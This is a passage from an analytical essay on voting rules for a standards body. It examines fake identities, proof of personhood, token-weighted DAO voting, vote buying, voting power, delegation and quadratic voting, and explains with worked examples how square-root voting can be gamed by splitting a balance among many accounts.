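up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c and costs c, so it never pays. No other false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike and rewards participation follows the majority more closely.

Suppose the seven stakeholders choose between 10 days and 45. Developers A and B are closer to 10 and the others to 45, so 45 leads by 5 to 2. If c is 0.15, 45 days wins with 95 per cent probability. A lead of four votes would make the win certain. In a large electorate the lead is usually much bigger than that, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) later extended the approach to arbitrary costs.

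For a small committee, though, c is likely to be tiny. If a shorter test is worth $10 million to developer A and a shell company costs $1,000, c is 0.0001. The 5 to 2 vote would then give 45 days a 50.03 per cent chance of winning, and an option would need a lead of 5,000 votes to be certain of winning. The body also has to set c for the stakeholder whose cost per extra name is lowest relative to what it could gain, and it can verify neither the cost nor the gain.

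The result also weakens if voters share the cost, as developers in the same trade association easily could. If the vote is tied at 2 to 2 and c is 0.15, two allies who each add a name raise their side's chance from 50 to 80 per cent, so each gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also prevents this, but it responds much less to the votes. It gives 45 days a 66 per cent chance in the 5 to 2 vote instead of 95. Even in a very large electorate, if c is 0.1 and each option has the support of at least a third of voters, the minority wins at least 40 per cent of the time.

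Charging for identities also lets wealth influence a vote that was meant to be equal. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) presents a prototype for managing shared software in which each identity has one vote. The prototype makes identities costly because anyone can generate cryptographic keys for almost nothing. A richer participant could therefore afford more identities, and so more votes, although Verlaan and Pouwelse describe the design as one in which money never buys voting power.

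In *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, Lenzi (2024) proposes asking voters for deposits instead of proof of identity. Voters deposit money on each option and get some or all of it back, depending on the result. Every additional participant makes votes more expensive for everyone, so a voter who takes part under two names loses more than it gains. However, Lenzi assumes that voters don't collude, don't mind financial risk and hold beliefs of a particular kind about their chances of changing the result. In a vote between two options, the best deposit on each is half of what that option is worth to the voter, and a campaign group with strong preferences may not have that much cash.

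A standards body could instead check only some of the voters. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, suggests looking at the votes first and then testing whether selected groups of them came from different people. In a vote of 25 to 6, like the Swedish one on OOXML, it would be enough to find seven different enterprises on the winning side. This would save a lot of work in a lopsided vote, but in a close one the body would have to check nearly everyone on the winning side.

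### A higher threshold for change

A body that can estimate the share of fake votes, but cannot identify them, can protect itself by making the status quo harder to change. In 2019, Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon worked out how much harder, and they later extended the result with Reshef Meir. Suppose a share s of all votes is fake, every genuine voter votes, and the choice is between a proposal and the status quo. The body wants the proposal to pass only if most genuine voters support it.

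In the worst case all the fake votes support the proposal. If it needs more than a share q of all votes to pass, then more than q − s must come from genuine voters. For this to guarantee a genuine majority, q − s must be at least half of the genuine share, which is (1 − s)/2. So

q = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

If 20 per cent of votes are fake, the proposal needs more than 60 per cent.

Genuine voters must also be able to pass a change that they all support and all the fake votes oppose. They have 1 − s of the votes, so 1 − s must be greater than (1 + s)/2, which is true only if s is less than one third.

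No other rule can avoid that limit. Suppose a third of the votes are fake and two thirds of all votes support a proposal. The supporting votes could be all the genuine ones, in which case the proposal should pass. They could also be half the genuine votes plus all the fake ones, in which case it has no genuine majority and should fail. The ballots look identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same result.

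Abstention makes the problem worse if non-voters' views differ from voters'. Meir and colleagues show that both guarantees are then impossible when half or more of the genuine voters abstain, even with no fake votes. If abstainers have the same views as voters on average, the one-third limit applies to the votes cast. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, organisers can rely on the defence only if they assume that those who voted are typical of everyone eligible.

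The same threshold works for a choice along a line. The body selects the largest number of days such that more than 60 per cent of voters want at least that many. In the example, this requires five of the seven stakeholders, and the result is 30 days, the same as with four phantom votes at the status quo. If G then adds four clones, it raises the result to 60 days, compared with the 90 it could get under the ordinary median.

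Developer A benefits from this defence even if nobody cheats, because the status quo is its ideal outcome. The defence also makes cheating easier for it. Developer A needed six shell companies to bring the ordinary median down to 10 days, but it needs only three to block any increase when change requires more than 60 per cent. Meir and colleagues define staying at the status quo as safe, so their guarantee does not protect against fake voters who want to prevent a change.

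If the existing standard were 120 days, the bias would favour group G. Any reduction would need the support of five stakeholders, and five want 60 days or fewer, so the result would be 60 days. The same seven honest stakeholders could therefore end up with a standard of 30 or 60 days, depending on what an earlier committee decided. Where no standard exists yet, the status quo is usually no requirement.

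There is still a good argument for letting people vote for the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, point out that organisers who offer only a list of changes have already decided, without asking anyone, that something must change. In their example, four of nine voters put one proposal first, more than any other proposal, but the other five prefer the status quo. This argument justifies including the status quo on the ballot. The 60 per cent threshold has a separate justification, the risk of fake votes, so a body that can reduce this risk should lower the threshold accordingly. Meir and colleagues suggest estimating the share of fakes by sampling, which requires some way to tell whether the sampled voters are genuine.

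### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential meant to show that an account belongs to one distinct person. Designers have tried to base it on social connections, physical traits and official documents.

Systems based on social connections check which accounts are linked to each other. An attacker can easily create a thousand accounts and link them together, but will struggle to persuade real people to link to them. As Conitzer and Yokoo explain, unusually few links then connect the fake accounts to the rest of the network, and software can search for this pattern. The method can stop someone from using a huge number of fake accounts, but even a few may be enough to change a vote. It may also reject honest newcomers who don't know many people yet.

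World ID is a biometric system that scans a person's irises with a device called the Orb and checks that they have not enrolled before. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft specifications for checking the person's face again later and tying the result to their credential. This should make it harder to sell a credential, since the buyer would need the seller's face to use it. In the draft design, a sealed section of a cloud server handles the raw biometric data and does the matching, so users have to trust that server. Anyone who can't reach an Orb, or refuses to have their eyes scanned, can't vote.

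The European Union is preparing a system based on official documents. Its digital identity wallet will hold a state-backed credential, limited to one per person, according to *Clear Human Web* (2026). The wallet can prove that it holds this credential without revealing the owner's name or other details. A related technique gives each credential a unique code for a given period. If someone voted twice in that period, the same code would appear twice, and the body could discard one vote without learning whose it was.

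Under current rules, which apply from 24 December 2026, only registered organisations may ask for the credential. The EU's age-verification system avoids this requirement by turning the credential into anonymous tokens, which websites can check without registering. *Clear Human Web* treats this system as a precedent for proof of personhood, but nobody yet issues such tokens for personhood. An international standards body would also need an equivalent for participants from outside the EU, or it would exclude them.

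Even a perfect credential shows only that a person exists. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such systems keep their guarantees only if people can't resell or share credentials, or let automated agents use them. A repeated face check makes it harder to hand over a credential, but it can't stop the owner from voting as someone else instructs. The steel producers in the 1980 conduit vote paid at least $430 for each recruit, compared with 50 cents for a fake comment, so requiring real people to turn up makes votes considerably more expensive to buy. The total was still small compared with the plastic manufacturer's lost profits.

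Voters on standards are often organisations, and proof of personhood is little help in checking those. Developer A could appoint a different director for each of its six shell companies, and all six directors would pass an iris scan. A company register would confirm that the companies were legally distinct, but to find out whether they were independent, the standards body would have to ask who owned them, who paid them and who told them how to vote.

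Such questions can also arise about honest participants. Campaign groups F and G might have separate members and aims but the same main funder. If the body counted them as one, there would be six votes, and the lower of the two middle ideals would be 30 days instead of 45. Giving votes to individuals would avoid having to decide whether groups are separate, but a developer with thousands of employees could then outvote everyone else without using fake identities.

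## What does weighting votes by tokens achieve, and who gains power?

Token-weighted voting does not require verifying voters' identities. Each voter's weight is proportional to the tokens it holds, so developer A gains nothing by registering six shell companies. Most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) use this rule. A DAO's rules run as software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and its token holders vote on changes. Shareholders vote in much the same way, with one vote per share.

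### Why the weights have to be proportional

Let f(x) be the number of votes that an account with x tokens receives. If holders can't gain or lose votes by splitting a balance between accounts or merging accounts, then

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for any two balances. Tokens come in smallest units, as money comes in cents. One account with n units must have as many votes as n accounts with one unit each, so f(n) = n × f(1). Proportional weighting would still be the only increasing rule that works if balances could take any value. The equation fixes f for every fraction, and a rule that always rises with the balance can't leave that straight line in the gaps between fractions.

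Other rules give holders a reason to split or pool their tokens. If votes equal the square root of the balance, 100 tokens give 10 votes in one account but 20 if split equally among four. If votes equal the square of the balance, two holders with 10 tokens each have 200 votes separately and 400 if they pool them.

A body concerned only about false names could accept the second of these rules, since nobody gains by splitting an account. But the body has to give an account with n units at least n times as many votes as an account with one unit, or the larger account's owner would split it. So a body that bases votes on balances and can't check identities ends up with a plutocratic rule, under which influence grows at least in proportion to wealth.

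Suppose the budget weights in the testing-days example are token holdings. If developer A splits its 60 tokens among seven companies, they still have 60 votes in total. Using false names therefore gains A no extra votes, provided the body counts every balance at the same moment. Otherwise, A could vote, move its tokens to a new account and vote again. But A doesn't need false names, because its 60 tokens already keep the standard at 10 days.

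### The case for token voting

When votes are weighted by tokens, anyone can check the weights. Ethereum is a blockchain on which many DAOs run. Its co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, points out in his essay collection *Proof of Stake* (2022) that if 10 million ether (Ethereum's token) back a proposal, nobody can dismiss the result as the work of hired trolls with fake accounts. He calls such a vote an imperfect and unrepresentative signal, but thinks it is useful alongside others, such as agreement among developers and polls of users.

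Token holders also bear some of the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a proposal would destroy $100 million of the tokens' total value but privately benefit a holder with 60 per cent of them. That holder would lose $60 million, so it would support the proposal only if its private gain were larger. Equal voting gives someone with no money at stake as much say as someone with a large holding.

Finally, votes cost money, which may deter people who don't care about the result. *Fungibility is All You Need*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that governing is costly and that whoever wants to do it should pay. On this view, low turnout is not a problem, because people who need a particular decision will buy the votes to get it and everyone else can sensibly stay out.

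The price is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because a buyer can resell the tokens. If $1 million of tokens keep their value, holding them for a week at an annual interest rate of 5 per cent costs about $960, roughly what a shell company might cost.

### Holders and everyone else

A person who owns no tokens has no vote, but can lose much more than a token holder, whose loss is limited to the value of its tokens. In the example, an accident with a poorly tested model could harm people who have never heard of the standard, and the budget column does not reflect that risk.

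Buterin makes a similar objection about blockchains. People who hold a currency as savings mostly want security, while people who spend it want convenience. Many people use Ethereum for purposes that have little to do with ether, such as playing games and registering names. If only holders vote, he argues, they will give too much weight to raising the token's price, even at other users' expense. Large holders may also own tokens in competing or connected projects, so they may not even want the price to rise.

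Users can buy tokens too, but the argument that whoever needs to govern will pay may not hold when a loss is spread across many of them. Suppose 100,000 users would each lose $10 from a decision. Together they have $1 million at stake, yet none of them has a reason to spend even $10 on tokens that almost certainly won't change the result. A single company with $1 million at stake wouldn't have this problem.

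Some defenders accept much of the criticism but want to keep token voting as part of a larger system. RnDAO, a group that works on how DAOs organise themselves, argues that token voting could be a useful base if extra mechanisms curbed plutocracy and gave more power to holders who know a project well. It values token voting because it reflects what people have at stake and is open to nearly everyone. In The Defiant, the venture investor Lasse Clausen agreed with Buterin's concerns but saw plenty of room to improve the process. These are reasonable replies to the objection that token holders are unrepresentative, but they depend on holders still having something at stake when they vote.

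### Buying and borrowing votes

A token combines a financial interest with a right to vote. Buterin explains that designers combined the two so that power would come with responsibility, but that holders can easily separate them. Someone can deposit ether with a lending service as security, borrow a DAO's tokens, vote with them and return them. Since borrowers owe a fixed number of tokens, they lose nothing if the vote makes the tokens worthless, and they could profit by betting elsewhere that the price will fall. The lender, who has no vote, bears the loss.

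Exchanges can do the same with their customers' deposits, and Buterin cites evidence that some have. Customers may not notice, or may not mind if the exchange offers low fees or pays interest. Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens for a time so that they can't sell straight after voting. Buterin compares this to a newspaper's paywall because voters can get around it by locking up tokens through an intermediary and trading a claim on them instead.

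Small holders also have good reason to sell their votes. Suppose an attack would cost each of 1,000 equal holders $100, and each holder's vote has a 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. Selling a vote costs its holder an expected $1, so selling it for $2 is profitable. But the sale costs the other 999 holders an expected $999 in total. An attacker could buy 501 votes for $1,002 and cause $100,000 of damage.

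Elections have defences against vote buying. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 analysis from Hacking Distributed, notes that it is usually a crime, that a secret ballot lets a seller take the money and vote differently, and that the buyer may never pay. On a blockchain with public votes, software can enforce both sides of the deal by holding a seller's tokens during the vote, voting as the buyer wishes, and then returning the tokens with the payment. The steel producers in the conduit case had to direct their recruits by walkie-talkie, but this software needs no supervision. Hacking Distributed built a working version for CarbonVote, a system for polling ether holders.

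If someone buys votes publicly, other token holders might notice and reject the result. A "Dark DAO" would avoid this by organising the purchases in secret. Participants would use secure chips that can prove which program a computer is running, so the buyer could be sure of their votes without anyone else learning how many it had bought. Hacking Distributed argues that identity checks would not stop this, since verified people can sell control of their votes too. The scheme relies on the chips being secure and on their manufacturer allowing such a program. In 2018, the manufacturer seemed unlikely to allow it.

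Vote buying has happened on Lisk, a blockchain whose token holders elect 101 delegates to run it. Two groups that paid holders for votes won 88 of the places between them. But when Buterin returned to the subject in 2021, he had seen far fewer outright bribes than simple economics would predict. He thought DAOs had been protected by community spirit, by immature markets for borrowing tokens, and by the large holdings of founders and early investors, who had more to lose from an attack. This last protection depends on unequal holdings, so a DAO that spreads its tokens more evenly also creates more small holders with a reason to sell their votes.

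Buterin suggests limiting what token votes can decide, or delaying decisions by perhaps 90 days so that users have time to leave. In an extreme case, users could copy the system and delete the tokens used to vote for an attack. This would hold each voter responsible for their vote, and would also punish people who had lent their tokens to the attacker. However, users would need to agree on what counts as an attack without relying on another token vote.

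### Weight and power

Even if nobody buys or borrows votes, a holder's influence can differ greatly from its share of the tokens. Suppose three voters have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. Three different combinations of these voters can pass it.

| Winning group | Combined weight | Members it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
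| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the voter with 50 |

In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed a measure of voting power that counts how often each voter is indispensable to a winning group. The largest voter is indispensable three times and the others once each, so their shares of the power are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The largest voter needs one of the other two to win, and those two can't win without it. The voter with one token is therefore as powerful as the voter with 49, and someone who wanted to bribe one of them would probably start with the smaller.

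In the testing-days example, developer A has 60 per cent of the tokens and all of the power. If A transfers 10 tokens to auditor D, A has exactly 50 left and can no longer pass a proposal alone. Any of the other six can give A a majority, but they can't pass anything without A, even together. A is now indispensable to 63 winning groups, and each of the others is indispensable to one. A therefore has 91 per cent of the power, and the others have 1.4 per cent each, whether they hold 25 tokens like developer B or one like campaign group G. Under the median rule, the transfer would raise the standard from 10 days to B's ideal of 20.

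Banzhaf's measure treats every combination of allies as equally likely, but in practice three developers are more likely to vote together than a developer and a campaign group. The measure describes the power that the rules give each voter before anyone knows what the others want.

It also assumes that everyone votes. In 2016, ether holders voted on how to respond to the theft of money from an investment fund called The DAO. Holders of only 4.5 per cent of all ether voted, according to Buterin, so a voter with 2.3 per cent could have outvoted all the others combined. Turnout in the fund's own votes never reached 10 per cent.

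### How few voters decide

Low turnout is normal in DAOs, and small holders have sensible reasons not to vote. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, explains that they gain little by studying a proposal and are very unlikely to decide the result. Those who own small amounts of many tokens to spread their risk would have to follow dozens of projects. He cites a 2023 study by Feichtinger and colleagues, which found that fewer than ten holders or delegates controlled most of the votes in 17 of 21 DAOs. A separate study of 50 DAOs found similar patterns.

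In the more recent *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026) examined votes between September 2020 and January 2024 on 39 platforms that offer financial services through software on a blockchain. On average, it took only four voters to make up half the tokens cast on a proposal. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all voters have equal weight and close to 1 if one voter has nearly all of it, was 0.67. The sample consists of large, active platforms, so it provides little evidence about small DAOs.

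These studies count accounts rather than people. A DAO will look less concentrated than it is if one investor uses four accounts. It may look more concentrated than it is if an exchange holds thousands of customers' tokens in one account, although the exchange may control all those votes. Under token weighting, splitting tokens among false names adds no votes, but a founder could still do it to make a DAO look more democratic.

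Hudson Jameson, who coordinated meetings of Ethereum's main developers for four years, told The Defiant that large parts of a token's supply often stay with insiders. Many DAOs begin by giving tokens to founders and early investors, so the distribution may have little to do with who uses the system today.

### What is a vote worth?

Rossello and colleagues also estimated how much voters value their votes. Only people who own tokens at the moment of a proposal's record date can vote on it. A person who buys a token just afterwards gets the same financial rights but no vote. Rossello and colleagues compared what each voter's tokens would have cost about two minutes before the record date and two minutes after. If they would have cost $1,050 before and $1,000 after, the estimated value of the votes was $50.

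Across more than 238,000 votes, people who opposed the status quo valued their votes 14 per cent more than people who supported it. The difference ranged from 8 per cent for proposals about new features to 42 per cent for proposals about business strategy. A 10 per cent rise in expected turnout went with a 16 per cent fall in the value of a vote, which makes sense because a single vote is then less likely to decide the result.

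Voters did not pay these prices, and many may have bought their tokens months earlier for reasons unrelated to voting. The main analysis also leaves out cases in which the price rose after the record date, because buyers in those cases might have wanted the tokens for another purpose. The results are therefore better evidence of the relative value of different votes than of their value in dollars. Even an accurate price would reflect a voter's wealth as well as how much they care.

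### Does concentration harm a platform?

In principle, concentrated token ownership could help or harm small holders. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models a large holder that wants to pass a proposal that benefits it at everyone else's expense. The danger is greatest when its share of the tokens is intermediate, because it can reach a majority cheaply and leave others with much of the loss. With very few tokens it would have to buy too many more to win, and with nearly all of them it would bear most of the damage itself.

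The cost of reaching a majority depends on how easily the tokens trade. Many trade in automated pools that hold two kinds of token and keep the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool has x governance tokens and y ether, buying n of the tokens costs

y × n / (x − n)

ether, leaving aside fees. With 1,000 tokens and 100 ether in the pool, 100 tokens cost 11 ether, but 500 cost 100 ether. Five times as many tokens cost nine times as much, so a shallow market gives small holders some protection.

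The paper tested the model on 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. It measured concentration as the sum of voters' squared vote shares, which is 0.43 for the budget weights in the testing-days example and 0.14 for seven equal votes. It then compared each DAO's concentration with the growth in the value of its users' deposits the following week, controlling for lasting differences between DAOs and for market-wide changes. A one-standard-deviation rise in concentration was associated with growth 3.9 percentage points lower. Growth was lowest when the largest holder had an intermediate share, as the model predicts.

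An effect of 3.9 points a week is suspiciously large. If it continued for a year, it would leave deposits more than 80 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. It may partly reflect temporary swings, or small holders who stop voting shortly before they withdraw their money. The paper found a similar pattern when it used free distributions of tokens to predict changes in concentration, which makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

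Deposits in DAOs that gave more votes to holders who locked up their tokens grew by 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points a week more than in other DAOs. This seems to conflict with Buterin's view that such locks are easy to evade, but a lock that a determined attacker can evade may still deter others. DAOs that introduced locks may also have been better run, which could explain some of the difference. Growth in deposits is also a narrow measure of success, because a standard can suit the people who use a platform and still harm people who don't.

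### Do token weights pool knowledge?

Another argument for token voting is that large holders will study a question more carefully because they have more to lose. Tsoukalas and Falk (2019) tested this idea with a mathematical model in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*. In the model, voters estimate an unknown quantity, such as the quality of a product, from private evidence of varying reliability. The platform adopts the token-weighted average of their reports, and everyone's tokens gain value if that average is accurate.

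If voters report their best estimates and all have equally reliable evidence, equal weights always do at least as well as token weights, and the gap widens as holdings become more unequal. Suppose the seven stakeholders want to know how many days evaluators need to find a certain fault. They have no useful prior information, and their errors are independent and equally large on average. The variance of the result, a standard measure of its error, is then three times as high under the budget weights as under equal weights, so the seven reports are only as informative as 2.3 equally weighted reports.

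Weighting votes by tokens can work better than weighting them equally if the best-informed voters also hold the most tokens. In one of Tsoukalas and Falk's examples, one of two voters has better evidence. Token weighting beats equal weighting if that voter holds between half and about nine tenths of the tokens. If that voter holds more, the other voter's useful information gets too little weight.

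Voters can correct for bad weights by misreporting. Suppose everyone in the testing-days example starts from a rough guess of 30 days, and campaign group F's evidence points to 50. With 1 per cent of the tokens, F should report 316 days, so that its evidence moves the average as much as it would under equal weights. Developer A should report a figure less than a quarter of the way from 30 to the number its own evidence points to. If all the voters adjust their reports in this way, the result is as accurate as their evidence allows. But each voter needs to know how reliable the others' evidence is, and the correction fails if even one voter honestly reports its best estimate. Outsiders would also find F's report of 316 days absurd.

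In Tsoukalas and Falk's model, large holders made more effort, as supporters of token voting expect, but only because they owned more tokens and so gained more from an accurate result. They would have made the same effort with equal votes. This weakens the argument for giving them more votes, although it doesn't show that a platform could check identities well enough to make votes equal.

The model assumes that everyone wants an accurate answer, but stakeholders in a standard often don't. Tsoukalas and Falk also say the model suits estimates of quality or amounts better than yes-or-no decisions. Its results therefore apply more directly to a factual question about testing than to a vote on what the standard should require.

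### What delegation changes

Many DAOs let token holders delegate their votes to someone with time to follow proposals. Buterin considers this a worthwhile way to help small holders, though it does nothing for users without tokens. It also may not increase the number of people making decisions, since thousands of holders may choose the same few delegates.

Whether delegation improves results depends partly on how unequally votes were distributed beforehand. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar, 2024) models holders who don't know what the delegates want and so choose one at random. Suppose three voters have 1, 2 and 4 votes, and each is 60 per cent likely to support the better option. The largest voter decides alone, so the better option wins 60 per cent of the time. If two holders who would otherwise have abstained each delegate one vote, the largest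 voter may lose its majority, and the better option's chance rises to 62 per cent.

If the voters start out equal, however, delegation makes them less likely to choose the better option. Three voters with one vote each would choose it 65 per cent of the time. If one extra holder delegates a vote to any of them, the chance falls to 62 per cent, because the votes are no longer equal. Gersbach and colleagues found that this effect almost disappears in large communities with equal weights. Real holders can also read delegates' promises and voting records, so they may choose delegates better than chance would, unless a delegate is paying them.

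Strnad prefers letting voters use only some of their votes. He considers decisions that have a correct answer and assumes that all voters want to find it and know how reliable their own judgement is. If the seven stakeholders in the testing-days example were equally reliable and judged independently, they could each cast one token and pool their knowledge as well as they would with equal votes. But developer A would have to give up control voluntarily, which it is unlikely to do if it wants a short test regardless of the evidence.

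He also warns that higher turnout can make decisions worse. Suppose one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is joined by two voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, each with one vote. The majority will be right only 79 per cent of the time. The two new voters could avoid this by abstaining or by delegating to the expert, if they knew who the expert was.

Delegation can't overcome a majority that already votes. Even if the other six stakeholders in the testing-days example delegated all 40 of their tokens to auditor D, developer A would still have 60.

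## Can a voting rule shrink the advantage of large holders?

A body could reduce developer A's lead by giving large holders fewer votes per token. The best-known rule of this kind comes from quadratic voting, in which v votes cost v² credits, so 100 credits buy 10 votes and 10,000 credits buy only 100 votes. However, economists designed quadratic voting to measure how much voters care, not to reduce the advantage of large holders.

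### The price of one more vote

The first vote costs one credit, the second three, the third five, and so on. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth. Suppose each extra vote has a 1 per cent chance of changing the result. A voter who values winning at 1,000 credits expects to gain 10 credits from each vote, so it buys five, because the fifth costs 9 credits and the sixth would cost 11. A voter who values winning at 200 credits expects to gain 2 from each vote, so it buys one. The first voter values winning five times as much as the second and casts five times as many votes, but spends 25 times as many credits.

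A minority can therefore win if it cares enough. Suppose raising the standard from 10 days to 45 is worth 200 credits to each of the five stakeholders who prefer 45, but would leave developers A and B worse off by 600 credits each. With one vote each, the proposal passes by five to two. Under quadratic voting, the five supporters buy one vote each while A and B buy three each, so it fails by six to five. If it had passed, A and B would have lost 1,200 credits in total and the supporters would have gained only 1,000.

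Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, proved that if all voters agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result, the side with more at stake in total always wins if and only if the price is quadratic, so that v votes cost v² credits. If v votes cost v³ credits instead, a voter who cares five times as much as another buys only about 2.2 times as many votes. Steeper prices bring voters closer to one vote each. With a price close to a flat rate per vote, the voter who cares most buys nearly all the votes and decides alone.

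In practice, voters won't agree exactly on the chance that a vote will change the result. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) examines what happens when they work it out for themselves. In a large group that mostly favours a change, each supporter buys very few votes because they are unlikely to matter. An extreme opponent may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result on their own. The chance that the group contains such an opponent shrinks as the group grows, so the expected loss tends to zero. A committee of seven can't rely on this result, although Lalley and Weyl cite calculations for smaller groups in which the loss was rarely more than a few per cent.

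Real voters may not calculate like this. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) think social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people voted. In the laboratory experiments that Lalley and Weyl cite, votes were roughly proportional to how much people cared, with some noise. But Lalley and Weyl advise against high-stakes uses without more experiments on a smaller scale.

The result also concerns what voters want, not what they know. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025) shows that when voters are uncertain, quadratic voting can do worse than a flat price per vote, because the rising price of each extra vote can discourage better-informed voters from acting on what they know. A standards body would face this problem if it used quadratic voting to decide whether 10 days is long enough to find a dangerous fault.

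The argument also requires each voter to buy all its votes under one name. Ten votes cost 100 credits in one account, but only 50 if split evenly between two accounts and 10 if split among ten. Several people can also save credits by colluding to spread their votes evenly among themselves. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats collusion as the scheme's most worrying weakness.

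Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated how much cheating a referendum in California could withstand, using approximations he had not fully proved. One extreme voter could do serious damage by posing as one or two dozen people, if nobody expected it. He thought the authorities would probably notice such large purchases of votes. An online body may have nobody to watch for them, and by his formula a cheater needs fewer false names when the electorate is smaller.

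### Money, credits and balances

People use the name "quadratic voting" for three schemes that work quite differently.

| How voters get votes | What an extra vote costs | What n accounts achieve |
|---|---|---|
| They buy them with money | Money | The same votes for 1/n of the price |
| They buy them from equal budgets of credits | Credits for other decisions | n budgets, so n times as many votes |
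| They receive the square root of their token balance | Nothing | √n times as many votes |

If voters pay with money, the result partly reflects their wealth, as it does under the pivotal mechanism. As Georgescu and colleagues describe the scheme, the body shares each voter's payment among the other voters, which compensates the losers a little.

Equal budgets of credits remove the influence of wealth. But the credits a voter spends on a decision show only how much it cares about that decision compared with the others on the list. A voter who cares strongly about all of them gets no more votes than one who cares slightly about all of them. If there is only one yes-or-no decision, leftover credits are worthless, so everyone spends the whole budget and the result is the same as with equal votes. The body also has to stop people from collecting several budgets. Gitcoin's *quadratic voting* lists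 the checks that organisers use, from government identity documents to membership rolls.

Some DAO designers propose giving each holder votes equal to the square root of its token balance. This rule doesn't measure how strongly holders care about a decision, because they keep their tokens after voting. A holder with 100 tokens can cast 10 votes whether it is desperate or nearly indifferent. Lalley and Weyl's proof doesn't support this version, because the proof relies on voters giving something up for each extra vote. The case for the square-root rule has to be that it makes the weights less unequal.

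It does so if every holder keeps a single account. Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, show that a holder's share of the votes rises if its balance is below

(total tokens ÷ sum of the square roots of all balances)².

In the testing-days example, this threshold is 24.2 tokens. Developer A's share falls from 60 per cent to 38, and developer B, with 25 tokens, loses a little. Everyone else gains, and campaign group G's share rises from 1 per cent to almost 5. Under the median rule, the running total now passes half at developer B, so the standard becomes 20 days instead of 10.

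### Splitting a balance

Developer A can undo this by dividing its 60 tokens equally among three companies. Each company then has √20 (about 4.5) votes. Together they have 13.4, while the other six stakeholders have 12.6, so the standard returns to 10 days. The others could split their balances too, but if everyone used accounts of one token each, A would again have 60 per cent of the votes. Only proportional weights remove the incentive to split or pool tokens.

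One variant lets a holder use the full square root of its balance on every proposal it supports. Splitting the balance equally among four accounts doubles the holder's votes on each proposal, although Kovalchuk and colleagues claim that this variant resists such attacks.

Opening accounts on a blockchain usually costs something, and supporters of square-root voting have argued that this would discourage splitting. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, tested that argument mathematically. Suppose an attacker has a tokens, pays a fixed cost p to prepare the attack, and pays c for each account it opens and votes with. If it divides its tokens equally among n accounts, it has

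n × √((a − p)/n − c)

votes. An equal split is best because moving a token from a larger account to a smaller one adds more votes than it removes.

To find the best number of accounts, consider an account that holds x tokens. It uses up x + c of the attacker's budget and gives √x votes, so the attacker wants to make √x/(x + c) as large as possible. This happens when x equals c, which means that each account should hold exactly as much as it costs to open. The attacker can afford (a − p)/(2c) such accounts, and together they have

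(a − p)/(2√c)

votes. With 10,000 tokens, no fixed cost and a cost of 0.01 tokens per account, a single account has 100 votes. The best split uses 500,000 accounts and gives 50,000 votes. With twice as many tokens, the single account would have only 141 votes, but the best split would have 100,000.

The split that yields the most votes uses half the budget on fees. An attacker who wants to keep most of its tokens can use fewer accounts. With 10,000 accounts, it would pay only 100 tokens in fees and have about 9,950 votes, which is a fifth of the maximum but still about 100 times as many as a single account gives.

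Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for every increasing concave rule, not just the square root. Under such a rule, more tokens give more votes, but each additional token adds no more votes than the one before. An attacker can find the account size that gives the most votes per unit of cost and open as many accounts of that size as it can afford. Its votes then grow in proportion to its wealth, so the rule is plutocratic. A different curve or a higher fee changes how many votes each token buys, but an attacker with twice the money still gets about twice the votes.

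### Fifty past votes

Bennett and colleagues also estimated what this attack would have cost in real votes at five DAOs, using the ten most recent completed proposals from each as of April 2026. For each proposal, they recalculated the combined votes of all participants under several rules, then worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to match each total. They used token prices and transaction fees from around the time of each proposal and set the fixed cost at zero.

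| DAO | Proportional votes | Square-root votes | Fourth-root votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

The fourth-root rule was meant to restrain large holders even more, but it makes the attack much cheaper because it gives very small accounts so many votes relative to their holdings.

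On Uniswap, an attacker who kept $74,900 of tokens in one account would have only about 1/259 of the votes it needed. Winning from one account would take 259² times as much money, or about $5 billion, so the square-root rule would be an excellent defence against an attacker who couldn't split its tokens. The same ratio implies that the successful attacker would split its tokens among roughly 134,000 accounts, each costing about 28 cents to open and holding about 28 cents of tokens.

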